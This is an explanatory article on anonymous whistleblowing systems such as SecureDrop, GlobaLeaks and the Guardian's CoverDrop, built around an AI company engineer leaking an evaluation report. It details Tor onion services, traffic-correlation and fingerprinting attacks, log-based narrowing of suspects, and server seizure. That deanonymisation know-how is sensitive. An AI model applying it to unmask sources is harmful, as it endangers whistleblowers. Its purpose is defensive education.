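# Anonymous submission systems for AI safety disclosures: SecureDrop, GlobaLeaks and regulators' intake tools

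## What an anonymous submission system is for

An anonymous submission system is a website, with the servers and working rules behind it, that lets a person send documents to a newsroom, nonprofit or regulator without giving a name, and return later to answer questions. The person who sends the material is the source, whether it goes to a journalist or a civil servant. A recipient is someone with permission to read it, and the operator is the organisation that runs the system and decides its settings. Philip Di Salvo examined 21 such platforms in 15 countries and reported in *The Rise of Digital Whistleblowing Platforms*, written for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that two open-source packages had become the standard: SecureDrop, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation in the United States, and GlobaLeaks, from the Hermes Center in Italy.

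Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a copy of an internal evaluation report. The results are worse than the company has admitted, and she wants someone outside to see them. She doesn't know any reporters or anyone at a regulator. She has a work laptop, a personal phone, and a file that some of her colleagues have also opened.

### The first message

Writing to the address on a newspaper's tips page, the obvious way to pass on information, can expose a source even if the reporter does nothing wrong. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025) explains why by comparing two sources. A political insider talks to reporters all the time, so one more coffee or phone call attracts no notice. An outsider has to write to a stranger, and the message leaves records with the email provider, the phone company and the reporter, any of whom the authorities may compel to hand them over.

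The first-contact problem is that a source has to send the first message before source and recipient have any trust or secure channel between them, so that message often identifies the source. Switching to an encrypted app afterwards does not erase the record of it. The peer-reviewed paper *CoverDrop* concluded that initial contact was the weak point, drawing on two workshops with British news organisations and a survey of what major outlets offered.

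Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013, had the skills to get round the problem, but it still took him weeks. Pyrgiotis and Weber reproduce some of his emails in *You received a leak, now what?*. On 11 January 2013 he wrote anonymously to the technologist Micah Lee because he could not find an encryption key for the filmmaker Laura Poitras. By 28 January he had a key but still wanted proof that it was hers, so he proposed that Lee post its fingerprint (a short string of characters computed from the key) on Twitter. "Would you go through those hoops?" Pyrgiotis and Weber ask. Most people would not, and the engineer probably wouldn't know that these steps existed.

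Myers describes two problems. The source needs anonymity, and each side needs the other's encryption keys before they can write to each other safely. Only the source has to hide, so a newsroom can publish its address and key, and a source can send her own key with her first message. General-purpose designs for anonymous messaging often don't make use of this. For instance, *Express* (2019), a research system that hides who is writing to whom, requires the journalist and source to agree on a mailbox address first, either in person or through a separate protocol, which is a strange requirement for two people who have never met.

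### Five jobs

A submission system has to hide the source's connection, recognise a returning source without knowing their name, protect the content it stores, protect the recipient from malicious files, and prove to the source that the site is genuine. A product can do one of these well and another badly, so readers learn little from a bare claim that a system is "secure" or "encrypted".

Hiding the connection comes first because internet traffic carries network addresses, and a website's logs ordinarily show each visitor's address. Tor is a network that passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay can see both who is connecting and to what. An onion service is a website reachable only through Tor, and it does not receive its visitors' network addresses. Someone who can watch enough of the network may still be able to link a visitor to the site by matching traffic at the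 two ends. The *Express* paper also points out that if only whistleblowers use a system, using it marks a person as a source. An employer that sees just one engineer connecting to Tor on its network could suspect that engineer without breaking any encryption.

An anonymous submission system recognises a returning source by a random secret it gives her, rather than by the email address or phone number an ordinary website would use. SecureDrop issues a seven-word codename that serves as both username and password. Myers puts the dictionary at about seven thousand words, which gives 7,000⁷ possible codenames, or roughly 8 × 10²⁶, far too many to guess. GlobaLeaks issues a 16-digit receipt for the same purpose. Because the system has no address for the source, it cannot send her a notification or a reset link. She has to come back to check for replies, and if she loses the codename or receipt,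 she cannot return to the conversation.

Protecting stored content depends on public-key encryption. The recipient has two mathematically linked keys: a public key that turns readable text into ciphertext, and a private key that alone can turn it back. The newsroom publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, so a stranger can encrypt a message that only the newsroom can decrypt, even though the stranger wrote it.

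Much of the protection depends on which machine encrypts the submission. With server-side encryption, the source's browser sends readable text over a protected connection, and the server encrypts it on arrival. An attacker who controls the server at that moment can take the plain text. With end-to-end encryption, the source's own device encrypts the submission, so the server handles only ciphertext. The SecureDrop design in use since 2013 encrypts on the server. According to Myers, end-to-end encryption would require JavaScript, code that runs inside the source's browser, and sources using SecureDrop are asked to switch JavaScript off for their own safety. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents an end-to-end replacement, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation planned to start integrating in 2026.

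Neither kind of encryption deals with metadata, which is data about a message rather than its content, such as its time, its size or the author field of a file. A system has to avoid collecting metadata or delete it. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the server keeps the date and time of each source's newest message and discards the earlier ones.

The recipient needs protection too, because attackers can also write to an inbox that accepts anonymous messages. Pyrgiotis and Weber cite a campaign against the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that began in April 2025, in which Chinese state actors posed as whistleblowers. One email offered a link to an archive of confidential records. The consortium concluded that the link was probably malicious, and that the sender wanted a reporter's login details to get information about sources. A successful attack would expose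 everyone who had written to that reporter before.

Snowden worried about whether the key was genuine, and a source has the same problem with the site. Onion addresses are long strings of random-looking characters, so she can't easily tell a real one from an impostor's. She usually copies the address from a landing page on the operator's ordinary website, so the security of the whole system depends partly on that page. Pyrgiotis and Weber advise newsrooms to put it at an address like newsroom.org/tips and never at tips.newsroom.org, because web encryption hides from the local network which page of a site someone reads but commonly leaves the site's name visible. A visit to a newspaper's website looks ordinary in a network log, but a visit to its tips server does not. Pyrgiotis and Weber also want the landing page to have no trackers and no logs.

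A threat model states which attackers a system should withstand, what those attackers can do, and what the designers assume to be safe. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), which describes a messaging feature in the Guardian's news app, assumes an adversary who watches all of a suspect's internet traffic and can seize her phone. It also assumes that the newspaper will not betray her. A regulator's intake form also depends on assumptions about attackers and about what is safe, even if nobody has written them down.

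### Anonymous or confidential

Anonymity and confidentiality are different, though people use the words interchangeably. A source is anonymous when neither the recipient nor the operator knows who she is or holds data that would identify her. She is confidential when someone knows who she is, or could find out, and promises not to tell.

In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who, according to Columbia Journalism Review, had built up 1,169 contacts on the encrypted messaging app Signal, all of them current or former federal employees. Agents took her phone and two laptops. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's reading of a court document, they told her to unlock one laptop with her fingerprint and then photographed the Signal conversations on it. A judge later ordered the government to preserve the seized material without reviewing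 it. Signal's end-to-end encryption worked as intended, but her contacts had confidentiality rather than anonymity, so their protection depended on the security of one reporter's laptop and, after the search, on a judge's order. When Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) announced SecureDrop, its co-founder JP Barlow argued that the press could assure its sources' safety only by arranging "not to know who they are".

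Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed only five reporters and editors, all at the Guardian, who said that sources rarely stay wholly anonymous to the journalist as an investigation goes on. If the engineer says that she works at the company, a reporter will want to check. Within a few weeks she may become a confidential source, whose identity the reporter knows, and she ought to know when that change is happening. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore treat anonymity towards an outside adversary and anonymity towards the reporter as separate properties, and say that the system should make the distinction clear to its users.

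### From WikiLeaks to public agencies

WikiLeaks was the model for later anonymous submission systems. It planned from early on to accept documents through Tor, according to a press report quoted in the blog *Opening Up the Rabbit Hole*, and its submission system received Chelsea Manning's files on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. WikiLeaks also selected and published the material itself, and two groups of imitators wanted to separate receiving documents from publishing them.

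On 15 December 2010, the Italian security specialist Fabio Pietrosanti proposed an alternative to WikiLeaks on a mailing list. "Maybe nothing will be done, maybe something will be done," he wrote in his opening message, quoted by Walton (2010). When a sceptic predicted legal trouble, Pietrosanti (2010), in *An idea of leaking alternative to wikileaks*, replied that WikiLeaks drew most of its liability from editing and publishing, and that his concept involved neither and would only help leaks reach the media. A prototype of GlobaLeaks followed in September 2011. The announcement, *GlobaLeaks get online! Come to see the first Open Source Whistleblowing Framework*, which survives in a copy forwarded by Pasteris, offered a kit with which anyone could set up a platform. It listed corporations and public agencies among the intended users, alongside media and activists.

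SecureDrop began inside a magazine publisher. Kevin Poulsen, an editor at Wired, disliked relying on a middleman like WikiLeaks and wanted the inbox in the newsroom itself, according to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*. He asked the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz to build it. Swartz made his first contribution to the code in 2011, under the name DeadDrop, and had a working version by December 2012. He died by suicide the following month, while under federal prosecution for bulk-downloading academic articles. The New Yorker put the system online as Strongbox in May 2013, and in October the Freedom of the Press Foundation took over the project and renamed it SecureDrop. More than a dozen copies were running by summer 2014.

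Poulsen's preference still shapes SecureDrop. Its documentation requires the operator to own the servers and keep them on its own premises, so anyone with a legal order has to serve it on the news organisation, which can then fight it. GlobaLeaks is more portable and has spread further outside journalism. Barcelona's city hall used it to open an anti-corruption inbox in 2017, and Italy's national anti-corruption authority adopted it in 2018, including its onion services. These examples show that public bodies can run this kind of technology. Regulators with a remit over AI, including the EU AI Office, now have their own online intake tools.

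### When the document names the source

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks, or their advocates, acknowledge that the systems are not perfectly secure. The more important limit would remain even if the software had no faults. A submission system can hide where a document came from on the network, but it cannot hide a source whom the document itself identifies.

In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most cases the anonymity set, meaning the group of people who could feasibly be the source, was small, and sometimes it was one person. Anonymity technology does little for someone in that position, and Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues doubt the value of purpose-built whistleblowing systems generally. That seems too strong for the engineer's case. The typical employer they consider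 is a hospital or a medium-sized business, and they accept that the tools cut the risk considerably when the group is large and the opponent is technically capable. An AI developer is certainly technically capable. Whether the group is large depends on the document. It is large for an evaluation summary posted to the whole company, but small for a draft shared among six people.

An employer can usually tell exactly how many people opened a leaked document. Workplace services such as Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 give administrators a log of who opened a document and when, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation notes in its account of the Natanson case. The government contractor in that investigation allegedly took screenshots of a document and pasted them into a new file, which would probably have removed some metadata, but investigators still detected the screenshots. Records like these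 can identify a source even if the journalist says nothing. According to the Tow Center's *Legal Protections of SecureDrop*, prosecutors in an earlier leak case dropped their subpoena to the reporter James Risen and then convicted the source using the government's own electronic records.

The file itself may further help the employer identify the source. Pyrgiotis and Weber list invisible watermarks unique to each reader, tracking dots that printers leave on paper, and the source's own writing style. A careful recipient can keep some of this from the employer. When New Zealand's Ministry of Education tried to find out who had given a Budget report to Radio New Zealand, its investigator interviewed more than 40 people. Some had opened the report online, while others had received it by email or printed it. He asked the broadcaster which version its reporter had seen, but it declined to say,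 and the inquiry did not find the source.

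## Hiding who connects: Tor, onion services and cover traffic

Employers log network connections as well as documents. If the engineer opens a regulator's web form in an ordinary browser at work, HTTPS, the encryption that most websites use, hides what she types. The company's network can still record the site's name, the time and how much data she sent. At home, her internet provider can record the same things. The web host also receives her network address. An operator can set its own application to discard addresses, but the hosting company or a filtering service in front of the server may still log them. For this reason, GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* classes a person who reports through a common browser as "confidential" and reserves "anonymous" for someone who uses Tor Browser.

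### How a source reaches an onion service

Volunteers run most of Tor's relays, and Tor Browser picks three from a public list to form a path, or circuit. It wraps the data in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. The entry relay, or guard, sees the source's network address but not her destination. On a visit to an ordinary website, the last relay sees the destination but not her address. Tor Browser usually changes circuits after about ten minutes, but it keeps the same entry relay for months. If it chose a new one every time, it would eventually pick an attacker's relay, even if the attacker ran only a few.

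An onion service takes more steps, because the server hides its address too. Constantinides and Rahimi (2026), in *The Cost of Stability*, set them out:

1. The server picks a few relays, three by default, as its introduction points and keeps a circuit open to each.
2. It signs a list of these introduction points and uploads it to several directory relays.
3. The source's browser uses the onion address to find and download the list.
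4. The browser picks another relay as a rendezvous point and builds a circuit to it.
5. Over a separate circuit, the browser sends a request to one of the introduction points, which forwards it to the server. The request names the rendezvous point and carries key material.
6. The server builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point, which joins the two circuits together.

The source and the server then exchange data through the rendezvous point, and the traffic never leaves Tor.

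| Party | Ordinary HTTPS visit | Visit to an onion service |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's network or home internet provider | Source's address, usually the site's name, time, amount of data | Source's address, her use of Tor, time, amount of data |
| Entry relay | Not involved | Source's address and the next relay |
| Rendezvous point | Not involved | Two circuits to join, but neither end's address |
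| Web host | Source's address and the time | The server's own connection to Tor |
| Receiving application | Source's address, even if it then discards it | No address for the source |

Hiding the server's location does little for a newspaper, since SecureDrop's servers are in its offices, whose address is public. Constantinides and Rahimi's main result, an attack that locates an onion service, therefore matters less for newspapers than for services with secret locations. The attacker repeatedly sends connection requests. For each one, he lists every address to which a watched relay sent data during the second or so that the request took. The next relay on the way to the server appears in every list, so he can rule out addresses that are missing from any list. When only one address remains, he starts watching that relay and repeats the process.

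All nine trials on the live Tor network succeeded, with a median of 260 requests and an estimated time of 2.2 hours. But the researchers owned the four relays on the path, so the estimate leaves out the time a real attacker would need to start monitoring each one. If that took four hours per relay, five of the nine trials would have run past 18 hours, after which the server may replace the circuit. The attack would worry an activist group that hides its server, but it does not identify the server's visitors.

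### Matching the timing at both ends

Tor forwards data almost at once so that people can browse the web comfortably. The timing of packets on the engineer's connection therefore resembles the timing on the newsroom's, so an observer who records both can match them. Tor's designers did not aim to stop someone who can watch the whole network.

*Flow Correlation Attacks on Tor Onion Service Sessions with Sliding Subset Sum* (Lopes, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such matching works on onion services. The assumed attacker is a group of internet providers in different countries that pool their records. The software first separates visitors to onion services from the services and excludes people using Tor to read ordinary websites. It then compares packet arrival times for each remaining pair of connections. The researchers tested it on sessions between clients and servers they ran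 in 14 locations. Of the matches the software reported, 99.5% were correct (precision), and it found 89.6% of the true matches (recall). Recall rose to 92% for sessions longer than six minutes, which puts anyone uploading a large file at greater risk.

The providers need to see both ends, though. If they can watch a fifth of all entry relays, and the source and the server choose their relays independently, they would see both ends of only 4% of sessions (0.2 × 0.2). But an agency that also taps the newspaper's own line already sees the server's end, so its share rises to 20%. Real recordings also have gaps, and *RECTor* (2025) lists the method among those that cope poorly with noisy or partial observations.

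An AI company would normally see only its own end of the connection. A government could get both.

### The German police cases

In September 2024, reporters for the German public broadcaster ARD revealed that police had used timing analysis on real Tor users. *Dark web*, a Deutsche Welle article by Linow and Muno (2024), says the Federal Criminal Police Office had tracked down an operator of Boystown, a child sexual abuse platform. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reviewed some of the documents. His post *Law enforcement undermines Tor* lists four successful identifications in one investigation. The authorities had been watching a growing number of relays in Germany for increasingly long periods, and used timing data to find a target's entry relay. A Frankfurt court ordered the phone company Telefónica to report every customer who connected to a relay police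 had named. The order allowed three months, but the police had what they needed after a few days.

The Tor Project replied that it had not seen the supporting documents, according to Malwarebytes' *Tor anonymity compromised by law enforcement*. TechRadar's *German authorities apparently cracked Tor anonymity* reports that the Tor Project also said the arrested man had been using outdated software.

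The reply fits two of the four identifications better than the others. Those two were of people using Ricochet, a messenger that turns each user's computer into an onion service. Anyone who has a Ricochet address can send it traffic and look for the effect, which nobody can do to a source who only visits a site. But Daniel Mossbrucker, one of the reporters, said that the other two cases involved normal onion services with current-format addresses. Nothing suggested that the police had exploited a flaw in Tor Browser, and Marx concluded in the post that the attack works even when Tor's software is working properly.

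Mossbrucker thinks submission systems are especially exposed. Very little happens on them until a source sends something, often a very large file, and a quiet server makes timing analysis easier. Marx wrote that the cases made him question whether to keep recommending onion services to journalists and whistleblowers. He also told Linow and Muno that he saw no evidence of a risk to people who only browse with Tor Browser. The engineer falls between these two groups because she visits an onion service, but she might do so for only twenty minutes on three occasions, whereas the German police relied on long monitoring.

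Mossbrucker advises using Tor together with a VPN, a service that first sends all of a person's traffic to its own server. Telefónica would then have seen a customer connecting to a VPN company, and the police would have needed that company's records too.

### Recognising a site from its traffic

An attacker using website fingerprinting needs to observe only the source's end of the connection. He visits a site many times through Tor and records the sequence of incoming and outgoing cells, the fixed-size units in which Tor carries data. He then trains a classifier on these recordings and runs it on a suspect's traffic. Lopes and colleagues credit Kwon and colleagues with the first such study of onion services. The attack in that study first identified onion-service circuits by their distinctive opening sequence, but in 2019 Tor added dummy cells that defeated this step. Lopes and colleagues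 built newer classifiers that work despite the dummy cells, with an average precision above 99%.

For years, researchers disagreed about whether fingerprinting would work outside the laboratory. In an earlier large test on real Tor traffic, it was effective only when the attacker watched for a small set of sites. For *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) ran their own entry relay for more than a year and collected over 800,000 traffic recordings. The background traffic came from real users and was recorded without their addresses or destinations, while the researchers used their own computers to visit 103 chosen webpages.

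They trained the classifiers on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada. The best one found 92.2% of the visits to chosen pages (its recall). When one visit in eleven was to a chosen page, 95.6% of the visits it flagged were correctly identified (its precision). An internet provider or employer cannot separate a user's circuits as an entry relay can, but without that separation recall was still 90.5% and precision 93.6%.

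Precision depends heavily on how rare the visits are. Shadbeh and colleagues calculate it as

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

where TPR is the share of visits to watched pages that the classifier gets right, WPR is the share it assigns to the wrong watched page, FPR is the share of other visits that set off a false alarm, and r is the number of other visits for each watched one. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of about 0.2%, precision is about 80% when r is 100. When r is 1,000, the same formula gives about 31%, so most alarms are false. Very few people visit a submission site on any given day, so a national internet provider that searched all its customers' traffic would mostly accuse the wrong people. An employer who is choosing between two suspects has an r close to one.

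The test used ordinary webpages, so the numbers may differ for onion services. In a separate test, the same classifier's recall fell from 95% to 58% over six months as sites changed, though an attacker can retrain it. Tor now splits some traffic between two circuits with different entry relays, which cut recall at a single relay to 29%. That feature does not cover onion services, and an employer would still see both halves of the traffic.

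SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for version 0.3 of the software, says that an observer on the local network might recognise SecureDrop from its traffic, but that research suggests this is very difficult. That assessment now looks too optimistic when the observer already has a short list of suspects.

### Two Tor users among 3,000 staff

An employer may not need any of these techniques. The addresses of Tor's relays are mostly public, so a company can easily check which of its computers connected to one. One of CoverDrop's designers calls Tor "a huge red flag" in Session's *Interview with CoverDrop author Dan*.

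Suppose 3,000 staff share the engineer's company network, and the company learns that a report reached a regulator on Tuesday afternoon. Before anyone checks the logs, each employee has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the source. The company then finds in the logs that two people used Tor that afternoon. If it is certain that the source used Tor on its network at that time, each of those two has a 1 in 2 chance of being the source.

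The company probably can't be certain who the source is. It might think there is only an even chance that the source used the office network, and that two Tor users is normal for an afternoon. Each of the two would then have about a 25% chance of being the source, compared with about 0.017% for each other employee. That would be enough for someone to look at their laptops, though it isn't proof. The company can also combine its network and document logs. If 60 employees opened the document, a Tor user who isn't the source has only about a 2% chance of being among them. So if only one of the two opened it, that person is probably the source.

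If the engineer connects from home on her own computer, the company's network log contains nothing about her visit, and the group of possible sources goes back to 3,000, or to the 60 who opened the document. The two colleagues who used Tor that afternoon may still come under suspicion. Her home internet provider can see that she used Tor. Her employer can't ordinarily get the provider's records, but a prosecutor might.

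Delaying a report protects the engineer by leaving the company unsure when it arrived. Waiting a week does little if the company later learns the exact time, because it will check the logs for that afternoon. Suppose that 20 employees use Tor at some point in the month, each on about one afternoon in ten. If the company knows only the month, the engineer could be any of the 20. A regulator that quotes the exact time of receipt in a letter to the company could narrow that to two.

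A source who comes back for replies is easier to identify. With the same 20 users, an average of two will appear in the log by chance on any afternoon, but only 0.2 will appear on both of two given afternoons. If the source made two visits from the office and the company learns when, she will probably be the only person logged on both afternoons. Constantinides and Rahimi used the same method of elimination against relays.

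### Cover traffic

With cover traffic, many ordinary users' devices send dummy messages so that a real one does not stand out. Tor hides where the engineer is connecting, but cover traffic can hide that she is communicating with a journalist at all.

*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) proposed an early version called AdLeaks, which used online advertising. A script in each advert would encrypt a zero and send it to AdLeaks. A source would install a modified browser that replaced the encrypted zero with an encrypted piece of her file, and an observer could not tell the two apart. The servers would combine many encrypted messages into one that decrypted to their sum, so a piece combined only with zeros would come through intact. Two pieces in the same batch would corrupt each other, so the software sent extra pieces and could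 rebuild the file from any large enough subset.

At 50 transmissions a day, AdLeaks would have taken about 21 days to send a 2 MB file, while every ordinary user's browser sent around 220 KB of useless data daily. The system had no way to send replies. The source also had to get the modified browser without anyone noticing, and the researchers preferred to distribute it on the discs that came with magazines. They built working prototypes of the servers and browser, and tested the servers on a research network.

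CoverDrop uses a news app that people already have. The Guardian deployed it in April 2025 as Secure Messaging, and Hackaday's *secure communication buried in a news app* (2026) notes that every copy of the newspaper's app includes it. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that when a reader leaves the app, the phone waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and then sends two messages. Both are nearly always dummies, but if the reader has written to a journalist, the real message replaces one of them. All the messages are the same length, and the phone encrypts them for the CoverNode, a server in the Guardian's offices.

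The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption and discards the dummies. It shuffles the real messages, adds new dummies to bring the batch up to a fixed size, and publishes the batch. Each participating journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message in it, but can decrypt only those sent to that journalist. Replies go back through the CoverNode in the same way, and every reader's app downloads them.

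An observer on the network sees that the engineer reads the Guardian and that her phone sends two small messages after she closes the app, as every other reader's phone does. Someone who seizes the phone finds an encrypted file of a fixed size, which the app creates whether or not the phone's owner has written to a journalist.

If 200 of the 3,000 employees opened the Guardian's app at work that day, the company's network log would narrow the source down to 200 people, compared with two for Tor, even if the company knew that the message came through Secure Messaging. But if only three employees read the Guardian on their phones, the group would be three. Millions of readers elsewhere don't help much against an employer looking only at its own staff, and installing the app the day before would look odd too.

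CoverDrop is faster than AdLeaks but still slower than a normal messaging app. In an example set-up from Hugenroth and colleagues, the CoverNode publishes a batch after receiving 500,000 messages, or after an hour if it has at least 100,000. With 500,000 to 5 million daily users, a message would wait there for half an hour or less on average. Replies can take longer because the reader's app checks for them at most once every 24 hours. A message must fit into 512 bytes after compression, which typically allows more than 800 characters, and cannot include attachments.

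The large number of users is the hardest requirement to meet. In that set-up, each active reader opens the app twice a day, sending four messages. A local newspaper with 10,000 active readers would collect 40,000 messages a day and need two and a half days to fill a batch of 100,000. It could publish smaller batches, but then each real message would be hidden among fewer others. Attracting enough users would be harder still for a regulator, because hardly anyone opens a regulator's app daily.

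The engineer could use Secure Messaging to tell a journalist about the evaluation results, but not to send the report itself. Hugenroth and colleagues expect the journalist to direct her to the post or SecureDrop for that, and she would still need Tor to use SecureDrop.

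## How SecureDrop handles a document, and what each machine can reveal

Suppose the engineer decides to send the evaluation report through SecureDrop. At home, on her own computer, she copies the newspaper's onion address into Tor Browser and reaches the Source Interface, the website that SecureDrop provides for sources. Going by the manual that SecureDrop (2026) published in July, her file then takes this route:

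1. The Application Server, which hosts the site, generates her seven-word codename. It also generates a second random name for the journalists to see. She can't choose a username, so she can't choose one that hints at who she is.
2. She uploads the report. Tor encrypts it on the way, but the server receives it in readable form.
3. The server encrypts the report with the newsroom's Submission Public Key and saves the encrypted copy to disk.
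4. A daily encrypted email tells the journalists whether anything arrived in the past 24 hours.
5. A journalist logs in to a separate onion service, the Journalist Interface, and downloads the encrypted report. This takes an access token, a passphrase and a two-factor code.
6. The journalist decrypts the report with the Submission Private Key, which the newsroom never puts on the server.
7. The journalist replies. The engineer logs in with her codename to read the reply, and the site encourages her to delete it afterwards.

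The weak point is between steps 2 and 3. SecureDrop's threat model allows for the possibility that readable text may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. The software tries to keep that text off the disk. When the security firm iSEC audited an early version, it reviewed a feature called SecureTempFile, which stops the server from writing readable parts of an upload to disk.

A second machine, the Monitor Server, uses a program called OSSEC to check the first for signs of intrusion, such as altered files, and emails encrypted alerts to the administrator. Both servers connect to the internet through a dedicated firewall, and the SecureDrop project tells newsrooms to keep the system strictly separate from the office network so that malware on a reporter's everyday computer can't easily reach it. The servers run a hardened version of Linux that blocks some common attacks on memory,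 and they install security updates every night.

The application is very simple and keeps its data in a single database file, with no database server. Myers says programmers will be "either amused or horrified" by this, but defends it because few people use any one SecureDrop and Tor makes every visit slow anyway. Simple software has fewer places to attack, and a slow connection makes it harder for someone to fill the disk with junk.

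### How strong seven words are

Myers's figure of about seven thousand words looks slightly low. According to SecureDrop's code page, its English word list is based on one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF list has 7,776 words, according to the documentation for diceware, a passphrase generator.

The Intercept (2015), a news site that runs its own SecureDrop, explains the arithmetic in an article on passphrases. A word chosen at random from 7,776 adds log₂ 7,776, or about 12.92 bits, which makes it about as hard to guess as 13 coin tosses. For seven words, that gives

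7 × 12.92 ≈ 90.5 bits, or 7,776⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ possible codenames.

This is about twice the number that 7,000 words would give. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need 27 million years on average to find one particular codename, or 13 million with the shorter list.

An attacker could guess that fast only with a copy of the server's data, not through the website. That data includes a hash of each codename, a value that is easy to compute from the codename but impractical to reverse. SecureDrop uses scrypt, a hash function designed to take a lot of time and memory, so each guess requires more of both. It also mixes in random data, called a salt, so the attacker can't prepare a table of hashes in advance.

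Codenames were awkward to salt. An ordinary website uses the username to look up a person's salt, then hashes the password with it. A SecureDrop codename serves as both username and password, so the server would need the salt to compute the hash and the hash to find the salt. Zhu (2015) proposed giving each SecureDrop its own salt, shared by all its codenames, which would at least make a table of hashes computed for one newspaper useless against another.

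Scrypt hardly matters when the attacker has to guess all seven words, but it matters much more if he already has some of them. Suppose he finds a torn note with the engineer's first four words and has a copy of the hashes. The last three words leave 7,776³, or about 470 billion, possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, he would try them all in under half a second. If scrypt slowed him to a million a second, he would need nearly three days on average, which isn't long but might give her time to notice that the note was missing.

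If he finds the whole note, hashing can't help. He can log in as the engineer, read any replies she hasn't deleted and write to the journalist in her place. He can also show that she visited the site, though not that she submitted anything. SecureDrop therefore advises sources to memorise the codename and then destroy the written copy.

### Opening a file from a stranger

Until recently, SecureDrop protected journalists from malicious files with two computers. Both ran Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and by default keeps no data after it shuts down. The journalist downloaded the encrypted file on the first computer, the Journalist Workstation, and carried it on a USB drive to the Secure Viewing Station, a laptop that held the private key and was air-gapped, meaning it never connected to the internet. Myers notes that a malicious PDF opened there could not even signal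 to its author that someone had opened it.

In a presentation, SecureDrop (2021) estimated that a round trip across the air gap took about an hour. The journalist could update the offline laptop only with another computer and a USB drive, so some newsrooms probably left it unpatched. The laptop's drive always contained the key and might contain files from several sources. A file that compromised the document viewer could reach the key and all of those files. Malware could then get data across the air gap on the USB drives used to carry documents away, or by showing a QR code for the journalist to scan with a phone.

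SecureDrop's *Migration overview* says that, as of late 2026, the project has "transitioned completely" to a replacement called the SecureDrop Workstation. The project will end support for the older Tails version by the end of 2027, so some newsrooms may use it for another year. The Workstation is a single laptop running Qubes OS, which divides a computer into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. Software called Xen keeps them apart.

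SecureDrop gives each of these virtual machines a narrow job. One called sd-proxy connects to the server through Tor and fetches the engineer's encrypted report. Another, sd-gpg, holds the private key, and a third, sd-app, runs the journalist's inbox and stores the decrypted report. Neither of these two has network access. When the journalist opens the report, Qubes creates a temporary virtual machine with no network, no printer and no access to other submissions, and destroys it when the journalist closes the viewer. Copying and pasting between the SecureDrop machines is off by default.

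An attacker who compromises the viewer with a malicious file can therefore read only that file. To reach the private key or another source's documents, the attacker would also have to break the isolation that Qubes and Xen provide. An attacker who did so could send the stolen data directly over the internet, which was much harder from the Secure Viewing Station. SecureDrop acknowledges this risk and relies on automatic updates, which the laptop installs before the journalist can log in.

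For most newsrooms this change looks worthwhile, because an unpatched laptop full of old submissions was a more likely problem than an attacker with an unknown flaw in Xen. A newspaper that expects attacks from an intelligence agency has more reason to prefer the air gap. The July manual's glossary still includes the old rule that the private key "should never be accessible to a computer with Internet connectivity", but the Workstation is connected to the internet and now relies on software instead of physical separation to protect the key.

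### The attackers and the assumptions

The published threat model is still labelled for SecureDrop 0.3 and describes the Tails machines. A separate document covers the Workstation. The older model remains useful for the servers, which did not change in the move to Qubes.

SecureDrop's threat model lists five classes of adversary. The most powerful is a nation state or law enforcement agency, which can record traffic on a large scale, plant hardware or software, and exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. A large corporation can record some traffic and attack specific infrastructure, mostly through known software flaws. An internet provider can record all of a customer's traffic. A dedicated individual can exploit known flaws. The fifth class is error by a source, journalist, administrator or developer.

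The engineer's employer is a large corporation, but its main advantage, which that description leaves out, is that it owns her work laptop. The threat model assumes that the source's computer is free of malware, and an employer's monitoring software can record the screen and keyboard just as malware would. SecureDrop's list of attacks does include a source who "uses tor2web or employer/corporate device". Tor2web is a gateway that opens onion sites in an ordinary browser, without the protection of Tor Browser. An AI company may also be better at finding new software flaws than the threat model assumes.

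The threat model also assumes that the source has genuine copies of Tor Browser and Tails, is on the genuine site, and follows the instructions. It further assumes that Tor's anonymity holds, which is doubtful against a government that can watch both ends of a connection.

The assumptions about the newsroom are just as demanding. The administrator and anyone who can physically reach the servers must act in good faith. The organisation must want its sources to stay anonymous, accept documents whatever they contain, and be ready to resist requests to identify a source or hand over submissions, even encrypted ones. SecureDrop can't protect a source from an operator that secretly wants to identify her, because the operator controls the server and can read everything she types into the site.

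### Seizing a server and controlling one

The Application Server reveals much less to someone who takes it away than to someone who secretly controls it while it runs.

If the police seize the server after someone has switched it off, they will find encrypted submissions, hashed codenames, and the time of each source's latest message. They will also find the encryption key that protects journalists' replies to each source, which only that source's codename can unlock. The server also holds some logs, but Tor has removed sensitive details from its own. Without the Submission Private Key, the police can't read the engineer's report. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises newsrooms to delete sources from the server once they have dealt with them, which would leave even less to find.

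The disk does contain one item the police could use later, the private key for the site's onion address. With it, they could run an imitation of the site at the genuine address. If the engineer returned for a reply and typed her codename into the imitation, the police could use the codename to unlock her key and read the journalists' old replies. A newspaper that loses its server should therefore warn its sources and publish a new address.

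If the server is still on when the police take it, they can also examine its memory. If the engineer uploaded her report at noon on Monday, police who copy the memory on Tuesday morning may find a readable copy of the report. By Tuesday afternoon, the 24 hours have passed, and they should find only the encrypted copy.

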